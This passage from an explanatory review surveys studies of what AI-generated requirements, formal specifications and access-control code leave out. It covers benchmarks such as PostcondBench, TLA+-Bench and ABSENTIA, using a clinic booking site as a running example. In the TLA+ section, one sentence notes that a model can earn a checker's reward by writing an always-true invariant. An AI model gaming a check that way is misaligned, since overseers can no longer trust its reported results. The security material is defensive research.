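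Sivakumar and colleagues' tool, LENS, comes closest to testing inference, because it looks for requirements that nobody stated. The researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the twelve interviews, which took place at the cybersecurity company eSentire. It proposed 104 unstated requirements, and two experts from the company judged whether each would save time. On average, the experts rated 75% positively, and they found many of the ideas new. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

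### Precision and recall

These results mostly measure something other than what models leave out, so they conflict less than they seem to with the evidence that models omit requirements. For example, a model might propose eight requirements of its own for the clinic's request, with the experienced designer's seven additions serving as the reference list.

| Where the requirement appears | Requirements | Number |
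|---|---|---|
| Both lists | Login, patients see only their own record, no double booking | 3 |
| Only the model's list | Text reminders, daily backups, phone layout, fast search, screen-reader support | 5 |
| Only the reference list | Staff see only patients they treat, emergency override, audit log, removal of departed staff | 4 |

*Precision* is the share of the model's list that is correct, and *recall* is the share of the reference list that the model found:

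precision = 3 / (3 + 5) = 37.5%

recall = 3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 43%

The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40 here.

A high validity score is compatible with almost any level of recall. If a panel of experts judged whether each of the model's eight requirements is valid for a clinic, they would probably accept all eight, which makes precision 100% by their standard. Recall would still be 43%, and nothing in the exercise would lead them to mention the audit log, because it isn't among the items they are judging.

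Even when a model only has to preserve what a text states, its output can be faithful to the text but leave much of it out. In *ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026), models split seven existing specifications into single statements. The statements were nearly always faithful to the source, with typical medians of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, but they covered from 35.6% to 93.5% of it.

Judges can't detect omissions by rating overall completeness unless they know what the document should contain. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), small open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral mostly scored 4 for completeness, but their fidelity and conciseness scores were only 2 to 3.

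### Why the high scores are compatible with omissions

Almonte and colleagues had experts score requirements one at a time, and they acknowledge that they did not score comprehensiveness directly. In one of their examples, a user opens an email account by giving their name, gender, mobile number and location. The model generated a requirement that the system check every field for completeness and correct format. An expert can approve this requirement without knowing whether the model also wrote one limiting who may see the user's location.

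The prompt also listed the nine quality characteristics of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, with an instruction to apply the relevant ones to each functional requirement. Security is one of the nine, and naming it sets P(r), the chance in the earlier formula that the subject comes up, to 1. The clinic's sentence doesn't mention confidentiality, so the model has to raise it unprompted. A model could therefore do very well on this test and still omit security from a document when nobody names it. Almonte and colleagues tried a simpler prompt only informally, and even that one referred to the standard.

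Working through a list of qualities also produces a lot of text. Each model wrote about 200 non-functional requirements for the 34 functional ones, and someone would have to decide which of the 200 the project needs.

The LENS prompt likewise told the model to look for unstated requirements and described the company's existing tools. The researchers had a reference list of the requirements people stated in the interviews, and the model's best run found every item on it (100% recall) with 73% precision. Most of the false items came from treating a description of manual work as a request to automate it. The researchers had no such list for the unstated requirements, so nobody knows how many the model missed.

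The experts' criterion would also have worked against safeguards. An audit log takes effort to maintain and saves its users no time, so the experts would probably have scored it badly if the model had proposed one. The tool did propose automatically transcribing and analysing recordings of employees' calls. That could save hours of listening, but it requires rules about who may read the transcripts. Sivakumar and colleagues write that their definition of an unstated requirement should in future take account of law, ethics and what the people affected would accept.

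ReqInOne measures how well a model extracts requirements from a text, and its instructions discourage inference. The agent must cite the passage that supports each requirement, which helps prevent invented ones, and Zhu and colleagues count requirements without support in the source as errors. If the source were the clinic's one sentence, a model could not cite a passage to support a requirement for the audit log.

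Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, do count omissions of one kind. They define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

where W(R) is everything a competent software architect would have to assume to implement R correctly, and E(R) is the part that R states. They collected 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions. In a human evaluation, their tool reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78.

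But the tool starts from unclear words in the text, such as "securely" in "patient data shall be stored securely", and works out what they leave open. "Staff can look up patient records" contains no obviously vague word for it to start from. Singh and colleagues cite a review of 137 studies, which found that tools in this field have consistently targeted bad writing rather than missing content.

### Business rules for a student dining hall

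*LLM-assisted web application functional requirements generation* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a case study from an Indian university institute, counted both missing and superfluous items in generated requirements. The institute had already built software to run its two student dining halls and had a detailed specification for it. Four models received a description of what students, the caretaker and the warden do with the system, along with templates for use cases, business rules and workflows (sequences of steps involving several people). Two pairs of authors scored the anonymised results.

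The table shows how many items from the institute's specification each model produced, followed by how many it wrote in total.

| Model | Use cases (25 in the specification) | Business rules (10) | Workflows (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 of 17 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19 of 19 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 30 | 2 of 25 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 of 28 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 6 |

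Claude 3.7 Sonnet found every use case but only two of the ten business rules, a recall of 20%. It listed 25 rules, so its precision was 8%. DeepSeek V3 did best on the business rules, with 50% recall and 50% precision.

Claude's specifications included two business rules and missed eight, but Gupta and colleagues still give it the highest precision for business rules and call its specifications the most complete overall. They calculated those scores only on the items that matched the specification, by checking how much of each item's detail was present and correct. Claude's two rules were thorough, and the missing eight didn't lower the score.

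The difference between use cases and rules may arise because a description of what students and staff do with a system already contains most of its use cases, while rules depend more on knowledge from outside the description. In the specification, for example, the caretaker approves rebates for missed meals according to the reason for the absence, its length and the hall's policy limits. A model can infer that rebates need some limit, but someone has to tell it what the limit is. Some of the missed rules may therefore have been local policy that no designer could have inferred.

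The researchers' own specification was also incomplete. DeepSeek proposed that students request special food at least three days ahead, which the researchers considered helpful but hadn't included. They left such additions out of the scoring. A generated requirement that doesn't match the reference may therefore still be useful. The healthcare study by Resendez and colleagues has the same problem, since it counted only matches with the experts' list.

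The study covered one small system and four models, all from early 2025 or before. Newer models may find more of the rules, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with them.

### What the analysts knew

*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, by Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues, describes a trial at the IT consulting company Fincons in which the reference for comparison came from professionals at work. The researchers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to specify part of a system that manages where and when broadcasters may show films and other content. They gave the models two presentations and a set of meeting minutes. Each model summarised these and then generated user stories 30 times, and the researchers selected a representative set.

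The company's analysts had written 19 user stories from the same documents. At least three had no counterpart in any model's output. Pasquale and colleagues explain that the documents contained too little about those stories, and that the analysts had filled in the rest from tacit knowledge.

The summaries may also have caused some of the omissions. The prompt included an instruction to leave out locations and countries, although the system is partly meant to control which territories may show a film. The researchers acknowledge that summarising increased the risk of losing critical information.

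Two of the authors also scored each story on five criteria, such as whether it was specific and unambiguous. They gave at least one unacceptable score to 3 of the analysts' 19 stories (15.8%), 4 of GPT-4o's 20 (20%) and 4 of Llama's 14 (28.6%). With so few stories, these percentages are weak evidence of a difference in quality.

The analyst who wrote the original documents found the drafts coherent but thought they described little concrete functionality. She said one of the longer drafts read like a high-level checklist. She estimated that starting from such drafts would save 10% to 15% of the time.

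### Objects without the links between them

Before writing code, a designer often draws a class diagram, which shows the kinds of thing the software keeps track of, what each can do and how they are linked. In *From What to How*, He, Chen and Cao (2026) tested this step with DesBench, a set of 30 small Java projects. For each project, seven models drew a class diagram from a description of the domain and three to six functional requirements. Two of the authors compared the models' diagrams with reference diagrams, allowing for synonyms.

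The models were good at naming the classes, with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.85. They scored 0.42 to 0.59 on operations, such as cancelling a booking, and 0.34 to 0.72 on the links between classes. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1, was the best or joint best on all three.

For the clinic, the classes would include patient, doctor and appointment, which are easy to find because the request mentions most of them. The ownership check for doctors depends on the link between the doctor and patient classes that records which doctor treats which patient.

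These scores don't measure inference alone, because the domain descriptions mentioned relationships as well as objects, and the models must have missed or changed some of the stated links. Comparing each diagram with a single reference also penalises valid alternatives, such as a design that connects doctors and patients only through their appointments. The models are again fairly old, and the only two from OpenAI were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

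### User stories by models and students

*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recall in this literature. It repeats an older experiment about a system for managing summer camps. In the original, 30 students each interviewed a customer twice for 15 minutes and then wrote at least 50 user stories. A researcher played the customer and based the answers on 53 user stories written by experts. In the new version, ten models replaced the students, with 30 runs each, and a model also played the customer.

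As in the healthcare study, a program compared the texts by meaning. An expert's story counted as covered if a generated story had a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet covered 96% of the experts' stories, the weakest model covered 58%, and the students covered 53%.

High recall was easier to reach in this setting than it would be for the clinic, because the customer held the reference list and an interviewer only had to ask about the right subjects. The coverage figures also seem to pool all 30 runs, so a single list of 50 stories would probably cover less. Quattrocchi and colleagues warn that the experts' stories mostly describe standard needs, which models reproduce well.

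The students may have done better than 53% suggests. By the same similarity measure, one student's list covered only about 1.4% of another's on average. All the students interviewed the same customer about the same system, so their lists must have had more than that in common. The program may have failed to match stories that expressed the same need in different words, though the researchers take the low overlap as a sign of human creativity. They set the threshold at 0.8 by checking how often people agreed that similar-scoring pairs meant the same thing. That check limits false matches but doesn't show how many real matches fall below the threshold.

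Two runs of the same model overlapped far more, by 25% to 56%. Running a model again may therefore produce many of the same stories without adding the ones it missed.

### Comparisons with experienced designers

Several studies have compared models with human authors. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) briefly reviews this work, including the summer-camp study, whose human interviewers were students. Comparisons with experienced designers are rarer. No published study appears to have given current models and experienced designers the same one-line request that doesn't mention security, then checked both results against an independent list of what the system needs.

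The closest study of what generated requirements documents leave out is *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025). Fifty people each described an idea for software in a web form. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of features from a single prompt. A freelance requirements expert had an hour to write a list from the same unedited description, without being able to ask questions. Each person then rated both documents for their idea without knowing which was which. On a ten-point scale for how well a document matched the idea, GPT-4's documents scored 1.12 points higher on average. The difference in completeness was not statistically significant.

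Clients are poor judges of whether a requirements document includes everything the software needs. Someone who didn't think of an audit log when describing the software is unlikely to notice that it's missing from the document. Hymel and Johnson note that their ratings measure the clients' perception, not how much of the necessary content was present.

Requirements work usually takes weeks of discussion, but the experts had an hour and no contact with the client. GPT-4's prompt set a minimum number of features. In early tests without that instruction, it produced very few. Its final lists averaged 38 features, compared with 33 for the experts. Both authors work at the software company Crowdbotics.

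The clients could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written a document, and they gave higher scores to documents they believed were human work. In *ReqBrain* (2025), only 50.7% of the requirements that judges thought were written by humans actually were, and the rest came from a model trained for the task. Readers therefore can't use a document's style to decide how carefully to check it for gaps.

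The 2025 version of *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* describes two older experiments that also gave people and ChatGPT the same input. In one, Ronanki and colleagues put six questions to ChatGPT and to five requirements experts, and ChatGPT's requirements came out as more consistent, correct and understandable. Those qualities apply only to the requirements that were listed, so they don't measure what was left out.

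Bencheikh and Höglund gave people and ChatGPT the same description of a domain and asked for exactly seven functional and two non-functional requirements, so neither could gain by listing more. According to Pasquale and colleagues' summary of the study, experienced participants still tended to produce more comprehensive requirements than ChatGPT.

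## What generated formal specifications leave out

A clinic that wants more certainty than a requirements document offers can ask the model for a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it. Tests try a program on only some inputs, whereas in *formal verification* a tool called a verifier proves that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing such proofs, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones and makes the model try again.

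The checker compares the program only with the written specification. In Jackson and Zave's notation, it can establish that the program meets the specification S, but not that S and the domain knowledge K together entail the requirements R. If S omits a condition, a wrong program can still have a valid proof. A programmer working from an ordinary document might notice the gap and ask about it, but a verifier reports success whenever the program meets S.

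### Two postconditions that are too weak

The formal specification of a routine usually has a *precondition*, which must be true when the routine starts, and a *postcondition*, which must be true when it finishes. Suppose a sorting routine receives a list s and returns a list r, and its postcondition is

r[i] ≤ r[j] for all positions i < j

An empty list has no two items out of order, so a program that discards its input and returns an empty list provably meets this specification. Requiring r to be as long as s is still not enough, because the program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The postcondition also has to say that the same items remain:

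count(v, r) = count(v, s) for every value v

The clinic's booking routine can go wrong in a similar way. Let A(d, t) be the patient who has doctor d's slot at time t before the routine runs, and A′(d, t) the patient who has it afterwards. For booking patient p, a model might write the postcondition

A′(d, t) = p

A program that empties the whole calendar and then enters the new appointment satisfies this. The specification also needs a *frame condition*, which states what must stay the same:

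A′(x, u) = A(x, u) for every slot (x, u) other than (d, t)

Even then, the routine may overwrite another patient's booking in the slot (d, t), so the specification needs a precondition that the slot is free. The clinic asked only that patients be able to book appointments. It is unlikely to mention that one booking shouldn't delete another, and a test that makes one booking in an empty calendar won't reveal the omission.

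### Soundness and completeness

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) judges specifications by two properties. A specification is *sound* if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Researchers can estimate both from tests, each of which pairs an input with its correct output. The specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every pair. To estimate completeness, researchers replace the correct outputs with wrong ones and calculate the share that the specification rejects.

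The table applies this to three postconditions for the sorting routine, with the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 3, 1] | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

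All three postconditions are sound on this test, but their completeness scores depend on which wrong outputs someone thought to include. Without [1, 1, 3], the postcondition about length would have scored 100%.

Experts can miss such gaps when they read a specification. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every returned element to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but returning an empty list would always satisfy it. The specification should also have required the result to include every element that occurs in both lists.

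### PostcondBench

*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) measured completeness on real software. It used 420 routines, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. Each routine has on average more than 20 faulty copies, called *mutants*, made by changing a line or an operation. A model's set of postconditions counts as correct if the original routine satisfies it throughout the project's tests. It counts as complete if it is correct and every mutant violates it.

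Five models wrote postconditions from the code, the accompanying comment, or both. The table gives percentages averaged over the three settings.

| Model | Correct, one try | Complete, one try | Correct at least once in five | Complete at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 25.5 | 80.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4 | 9.4 | 39.5 | 14.4 |
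| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.5 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0 | 4.4 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sets of postconditions more often than GPT-5, but only a third of its correct sets were complete, compared with about half of GPT-5's. Weaker postconditions are easier to satisfy, so a high correctness score can be partly due to writing weaker ones. The standard for completeness is strict, since a set that misses even one mutant fails.

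Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct set of conditions from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to reject a mutant. In 78%, the conditions constrained the routine's return value too loosely. They might check its type, a rough range or a special case, but not the main calculation. More than a third of the 50 cases involved a simple value such as a number, so complicated data wasn't the main obstacle. In another 16%, the conditions left part of an object's state unconstrained, an omission of the kind that lets the booking routine empty the calendar. In the other 6%, the conditions lacked basic guards, so the check itself crashed on the mutant's output.

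Models wrote complete specifications less often for routines that depend on the rest of the project. In Python, they did so for 9.0% of self-contained routines and 3.5% of dependent ones. In Java, the figures were 31.6% and 18.8%.

Like TestJack, this benchmark can't reveal safeguards that the original code lacks, and it may count a postcondition that requires one as incorrect. It can also miss safeguards that the code has, because Zhang and Zhai kept a mutant only if it failed the project's existing tests. In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 34% failed because they required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. Some of these requirements may have been sensible ones that the developers had overlooked, but the benchmark can't distinguish them from unneeded ones.

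### When the code misleads the model

A specification taken from existing code may also describe the code's mistakes as intended behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems, of which 903 programs gave wrong answers. Three models, with thinking turned off, wrote a formal specification from the problem text and a program, without being told whether the program was right. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

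A faithful specification should make verification fail on a faulty program. If a faulty program passes, the specification is either *weak*, because it doesn't exclude the error, or *misled*, because it describes the faulty behaviour as correct.

| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Faulty programs verified (of 903) | Misled / weak | Faulty programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
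| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 / 35 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 / 6 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 78 | 69 | 36 / 33 | 24.3% |

With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the verifier approved more faulty programs than correct ones. The collection contains nearly twice as many faulty programs as correct ones, so the ratio would be better for ordinary code. But 9.2% of the faulty programs passed, compared with 14.6% of the correct ones, so a successful proof was weak evidence that a program did what the problem asked. A proof was stronger evidence with GPT-5.5's specifications, which let through 3.7% of the faulty programs and 25.2% of the correct ones.

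Most of the specifications not counted as faithful had invalid syntax, misstated the requirement or couldn't be classified, rather than approving a faulty program. The researchers couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so its share of faithful ones may be higher than 26%.

Successful proofs were less common when the models saw the problem text as well as the code. For correct programs, the verifier approved 22.7% of specifications written from the code alone and 18.5% of those written from the code and the problem text. One problem defined a shape step by step, while the program used a short formula. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it also had the problem text, it wrote a step-by-step definition that the verifier couldn't connect to the formula. A team that judges its tools by the number of successful proofs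 would tend to favour specifications that repeat the code.

### Weak conditions that tests exposed

Tests can reveal a weak specification even when the program is right. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks each test using only the routine's preconditions and postconditions, not its code, so a test can fail because the postcondition doesn't guarantee the expected answer.

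Faria and colleagues analysed 165 of Claude Opus 4.5's failed attempts. In seven, the code passed verification but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition. In one attempt, the model specified a routine that searches a list for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. The postcondition covered a result of −1 and results of 0 or more, but it didn't exclude −2. The code never returned −2, so it passed verification, but the tests failed because a routine that always returned −2 would also have met the specification.

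Those seven were intermediate attempts. In the final results, the preconditions and postconditions for 106 of 110 programs (96.4%) were logically equivalent to the experts'. Of the other four programs, one had an overly strong postcondition and three had overly weak preconditions. This high share is compatible with PostcondBench because these were small programs such as searches and sorts, the models received tests that showed the intended results, and they could revise their work after each failure.

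Weak tests can hide weak specifications. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) had 24 older models write preconditions and postconditions from descriptions of 40 small programs. The researchers' own tests exercised every branch of the programs, but more tests, generated automatically, showed that 9.6% of the accepted postconditions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong.

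None of the 24 models solved a task to find the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defined as a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests but missed the stated restriction to letters and also counted repeated digits, as in "11".

### What these benchmarks leave untested

All of these studies score a specification against behaviour that the description, the code or the tests already determine. Contest problems are also unusually detailed, as Wang and colleagues point out. The results therefore mainly show how much information models lose when they translate it into formal conditions. They provide little evidence of how well models infer unstated requirements from the domain. A clinic that supplies a one-sentence description would probably get a less complete specification.

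Specifying the booking routine takes both skills. The request directly implies that the slot should contain the new patient. It doesn't state that other appointments should stay unchanged, but anyone who understands what booking means would expect that. The precondition that the slot must be free depends on the custom against double booking.

In two evaluations involving formal models of designs, language models likewise did not have to work out which properties matter. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas* (2025) reports that language models generally did well at turning a property stated in English into a formula in Alloy, a language for describing the objects in a system and the relations between them. *SysMoBench* (2025), which tests formal models of real distributed systems, gives the language model invariants written by experts to adapt to the system.

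### Invariants for whole systems

An *invariant* is a property that must hold in every state a system can reach. Designers often write invariants for distributed systems in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a starting state and a set of possible steps. A program called a model checker then explores the states those steps can produce. If it finds a state that violates an invariant, it shows the steps that led there.

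Suppose the clinic's booking page first checks that a slot is free and then saves the appointment. A model checker would try the order in which two patients both pass the check before the page saves either appointment. That order double-books the slot, but the checker reports this only if the specification contains the invariant "no slot has two appointments".

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Specula* that real code rarely states its invariants, and that for well-known protocols agents often use the textbook ones even where a system deliberately departs from them. For example, a textbook invariant for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, requires that any entry reported as committed is already in durable storage. The database MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once most machines hold it in memory, which is faster but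 gives up that guarantee. Applying the textbook invariant would add an unneeded requirement and flag intended behaviour as a bug.

Their tool, Specula, found the weaker rule that MongoDB does follow by reading the project's revision history. It uses coding agents to look for invariants in code, tests, comments and bug reports, and to cite evidence for each one. Across 48 systems, it found 249 bugs. The researchers have reported 89 of them, and developers have confirmed 68. Agents can evidently recover many useful invariants when a project contains evidence of them. But nobody knows how many Specula missed, because there is no full list of the invariants these systems need. Software for a new clinic also has no revision history for agents to read.

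Models do much worse when they write TLA+ from a description alone. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of 2025 specify 100 systems. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications passed the model checker. Most failures occurred because the model's names differed from those in the file that lists what to check, not because invariants were missing. Supplying the names raised its pass rate to 26%.

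The specifications that passed often proved little. The three models wrote 300 specifications, and 30 (10%) passed. Nine of these described a system that never leaves its starting state. Another nine checked only that each variable held the right kind of value, which for the clinic would mean that every slot contains either a patient or nothing. The remaining 12 (4% of the 300) checked something about the system's behaviour.

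A stricter test lowered the figure to 1.7%, but that result is hard to interpret. The researchers replaced each invariant with the word "TRUE" and counted a specification as meaningful only if it then failed, yet weakening an invariant that already holds shouldn't normally cause a failure. They also counted 12 specifications as not meaningful because the test didn't apply to them.

Passing the checker is also a poor training reward because a model can earn it by writing an invariant that is always true. *TLA-Prover* (2026) therefore tests whether altered versions of a specification still pass. Its best trained model met this stricter test on 9 of 30 problems.

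The input could also include domain knowledge. In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan list the lack of domain models among the barriers to turning requirements into formal specifications. They propose giving the language model an *ontology*, a structured description of a field's concepts and how they relate, but they haven't yet tested how much it helps.

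### The case for intent formalization

Lahiri argues that researchers should concentrate on *intent formalization*, translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. In his example, a user asks to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. A formal condition makes explicit whether the user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that appeared twice.

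The specification can be a few tests, a condition that the program checks as it runs, or a full set of logical conditions for a verifier. A team can therefore put in as much effort as the software warrants.

TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, shows how users could help specify a program without learning formal notation. It generates several programs for a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to pick the right result. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to decide whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the tool discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

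The main objection is that no formal method can check a specification against unstated intent. Lahiri accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck. Measuring completeness with mutants doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to decide which behaviour is wrong.

TiCoder can draw out a user's unstated intent, but only where its candidate programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis found that programs written from an underspecified request often agree. If every candidate for the clinic's site lets patient 1041 open record 1042, TiCoder won't ask about it. The clinic would immediately reject that example if it saw it, but something other than disagreement between programs would have to produce it. Access policies written as code have the same limitation, since a tool can prove that a policy enforces a rule only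 after somebody has supplied the rule.

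## How a vague request becomes missing access control

The clinic asked that "staff can look up patient records". "Staff" names a group of people, and software usually represents a group as a role, so a model can turn the whole request into a rule about roles. The request doesn't specify which nurse may open which record.

### One sentence, two rules

A requirements document might restate the request as "authorised clinical staff shall be able to view patient records". The program then needs a definition of "authorised", and the easiest one is the person's role:

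```
allow(person, record) if
    person is logged in
    and person.role == "nurse"
```

A large clinic needs one more condition:

```
allow(person, record) if
    person is logged in
    and person.role == "nurse"
    and assignments contains (person.id, record.patient_id)
```

The first rule looks only at the person. The second depends on a pair, a person and a record.

Suppose the clinic has 40 nurses and 5,000 patients, and each nurse treats 25 patients. The first rule allows 40 × 5,000 = 200,000 combinations of nurse and record, and the second allows 40 × 25 = 1,000. So the clinic would refuse 99.5% of the access that the first rule grants.

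Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the flaw in these terms. Let P(q) be the decision that the application's owner intends for a request q, and P′(q) the decision that the code makes. The application has an access-control flaw if this set isn't empty:

{ q : P(q) = deny and P′(q) = allow }

An access rule can err by letting in somebody it should keep out, or by turning away somebody who should get in. The role rule wrongly allows 199,000 combinations and wrongly denies none, so every nurse can do her job and nobody complains.

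### Why a demonstration doesn't reveal it

To show the clinic its new site, somebody logs in as a nurse and opens the record of one of her patients, which both rules allow. A tester who opened records at random would trigger the fault almost every time, but would see a nurse looking at a patient's record, which is what the clinic asked for. Only a tester who already had the assignment rule in mind would count this as a failure. In the earlier formula for how many outputs someone must check, the chance of noticing the violation is therefore close to zero, although nearly every output contains one. The program does its stated job, like the chip designs that worked but failed their security tests.

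### Conditions that the sentence did state

A model can write the same role-only rule even when the sentence mentions the assignment. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude translate sentences about access into Rego, a language for writing access rules that a separate program enforces. One of the recurring failures they list is turning "the assigned nurse" into a rule that only checks whether the person's role is "nurse".

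With one plain prompt, Claude returned code for only 77 of the 372 sentences. Five of those contained an ownership condition, such as "their own records", and the code omitted it for three (60%). Nine restricted access by status, such as "pending", and the code omitted that restriction for four (44%). These samples are too small to support the percentages. The 95% confidence interval for three omissions in five runs from about 15% to 95%. The 77 sentences were also probably simpler than the rest.

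The third problem the study reports is that the code for five of eight prohibitions had no working rule to deny the action. I give this less weight because, in the pattern the study describes, the code refuses everything by default, so the action stays blocked unless another rule allows it.

When a model drops a stated condition, it has mistranslated the request rather than failed to infer something. In the terms of the incompleteness test, the sentence entailed the obligation and the code lost it, whereas "staff can look up patient records" never entailed it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's tool searches the original sentence for ownership or status wording and sends the code back to the model if the code has no matching condition. On the same sentences, this reduced both kinds of omission to zero. But the clinic's sentence contains no such wording, so the search would find nothing to compare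 and the role-only rule would pass.

### A missing relation instead of a bad line

Security teams already have tools that check code for flaws without running it. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tools miss flaws like the clinic's by comparing two pages of an invoicing application, both of which require a login.

The first page searches invoices. It copies the user's search text into an SQL database command, so an attacker can type text that changes the command, which is called SQL injection. A tool can detect this flaw by tracing the path from the user's text to the database, because that path is dangerous in any application. The fix is to pass the text separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

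The second page takes an invoice number from the web address and returns that invoice. No line is wrong by itself, and the same code would be correct in a company where everybody shares invoices. Here it is a flaw because each invoice belongs to one account, and the code doesn't check that the person asking has access to that account. The fix adds this check to the database query as a condition, like the last line of the second nurse rule.

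A tool therefore needs to know what access this particular application is meant to allow, which no general rule can supply. A tool can point to a dangerous path in the code, but to establish that a check is missing, it has to examine the whole application, since another part of the program might already restrict people to their own invoices.

### Finding the missing check

ABSENTIA directs a language model through this search. It first maps the application's *routes*, the addresses and actions the server responds to. For each route, an agent writes down what the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces it, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. If the agent can describe such a request, it reports the route to a human reviewer.

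Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications, which had a median of 220 routes. It found 19 of the flaws, and in 17 of those cases it correctly stopped reporting the flaw once the developers had fixed it. Two standard tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none, although Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the same code. Their failure was predictable because neither tool has rules that could express who owns what.

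The more informative comparison is between versions that all use the same model, MiniMax-2.5.

| How the model searched | Known flaws found (of 30) | Reports per case | Reports that a second model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely, across the whole application | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One route at a time | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One route at a time, stating and attacking a guarantee | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

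The free search was allowed up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and it usually ended because the agent declared itself finished. Making the agent visit every route produced nearly all of the improvement.

A maintainer would still have a lot to read, and the last column may make the full method look better than it is. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing the second model's verdicts confirmed 42% of the full method's reports and 43% of those from the version above it in the table. A run cost a median of $44. In eight of the 11 cases that ABSENTIA missed, an agent had read the faulty route but not reported the flaw.

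Coding agents do much better when told where to look. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex, both running a DeepSeek model, single routes from before and after a real repair, and asked them to find access-control flaws. The agents flagged 92% and 97% of the faulty versions, but also 12% and 23% of the repaired ones. The flaws and the model differed from ABSENTIA's, but together the two studies suggest that models can usually recognise a missing check when they are examining a page for one, but are much worse at deciding to examine that page.

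### Checks that test the wrong thing

Yang and colleagues' tool, FLINT, found 112 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source applications. The researchers confirmed each with a working attack from an ordinary user's account. The program had no access check in 40 cases, and in another 41 it checked access to the wrong object.

One application lets users cancel access tokens, which other programs use to log in on their behalf. Before deleting a token, it checks whether the user may delete a token that belongs to them. This check always passes because the application takes the owner's name from the user's own account, not from the stored token. It then deletes whichever token the request specified, even if it belongs to someone else. A clinic's program would have the same flaw if it checked whether a nurse may read a record assigned to that nurse, then displayed record 1042 without checking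 who that record was assigned to.

The model that FLINT uses found no flaw in this code. When the researchers asked whether the code restricted the deletion, the model pointed to the useless check. FLINT therefore lets the model propose checks but requires a conventional program to verify that each one concerns the right person and the right record.

### Applications built mostly by AI

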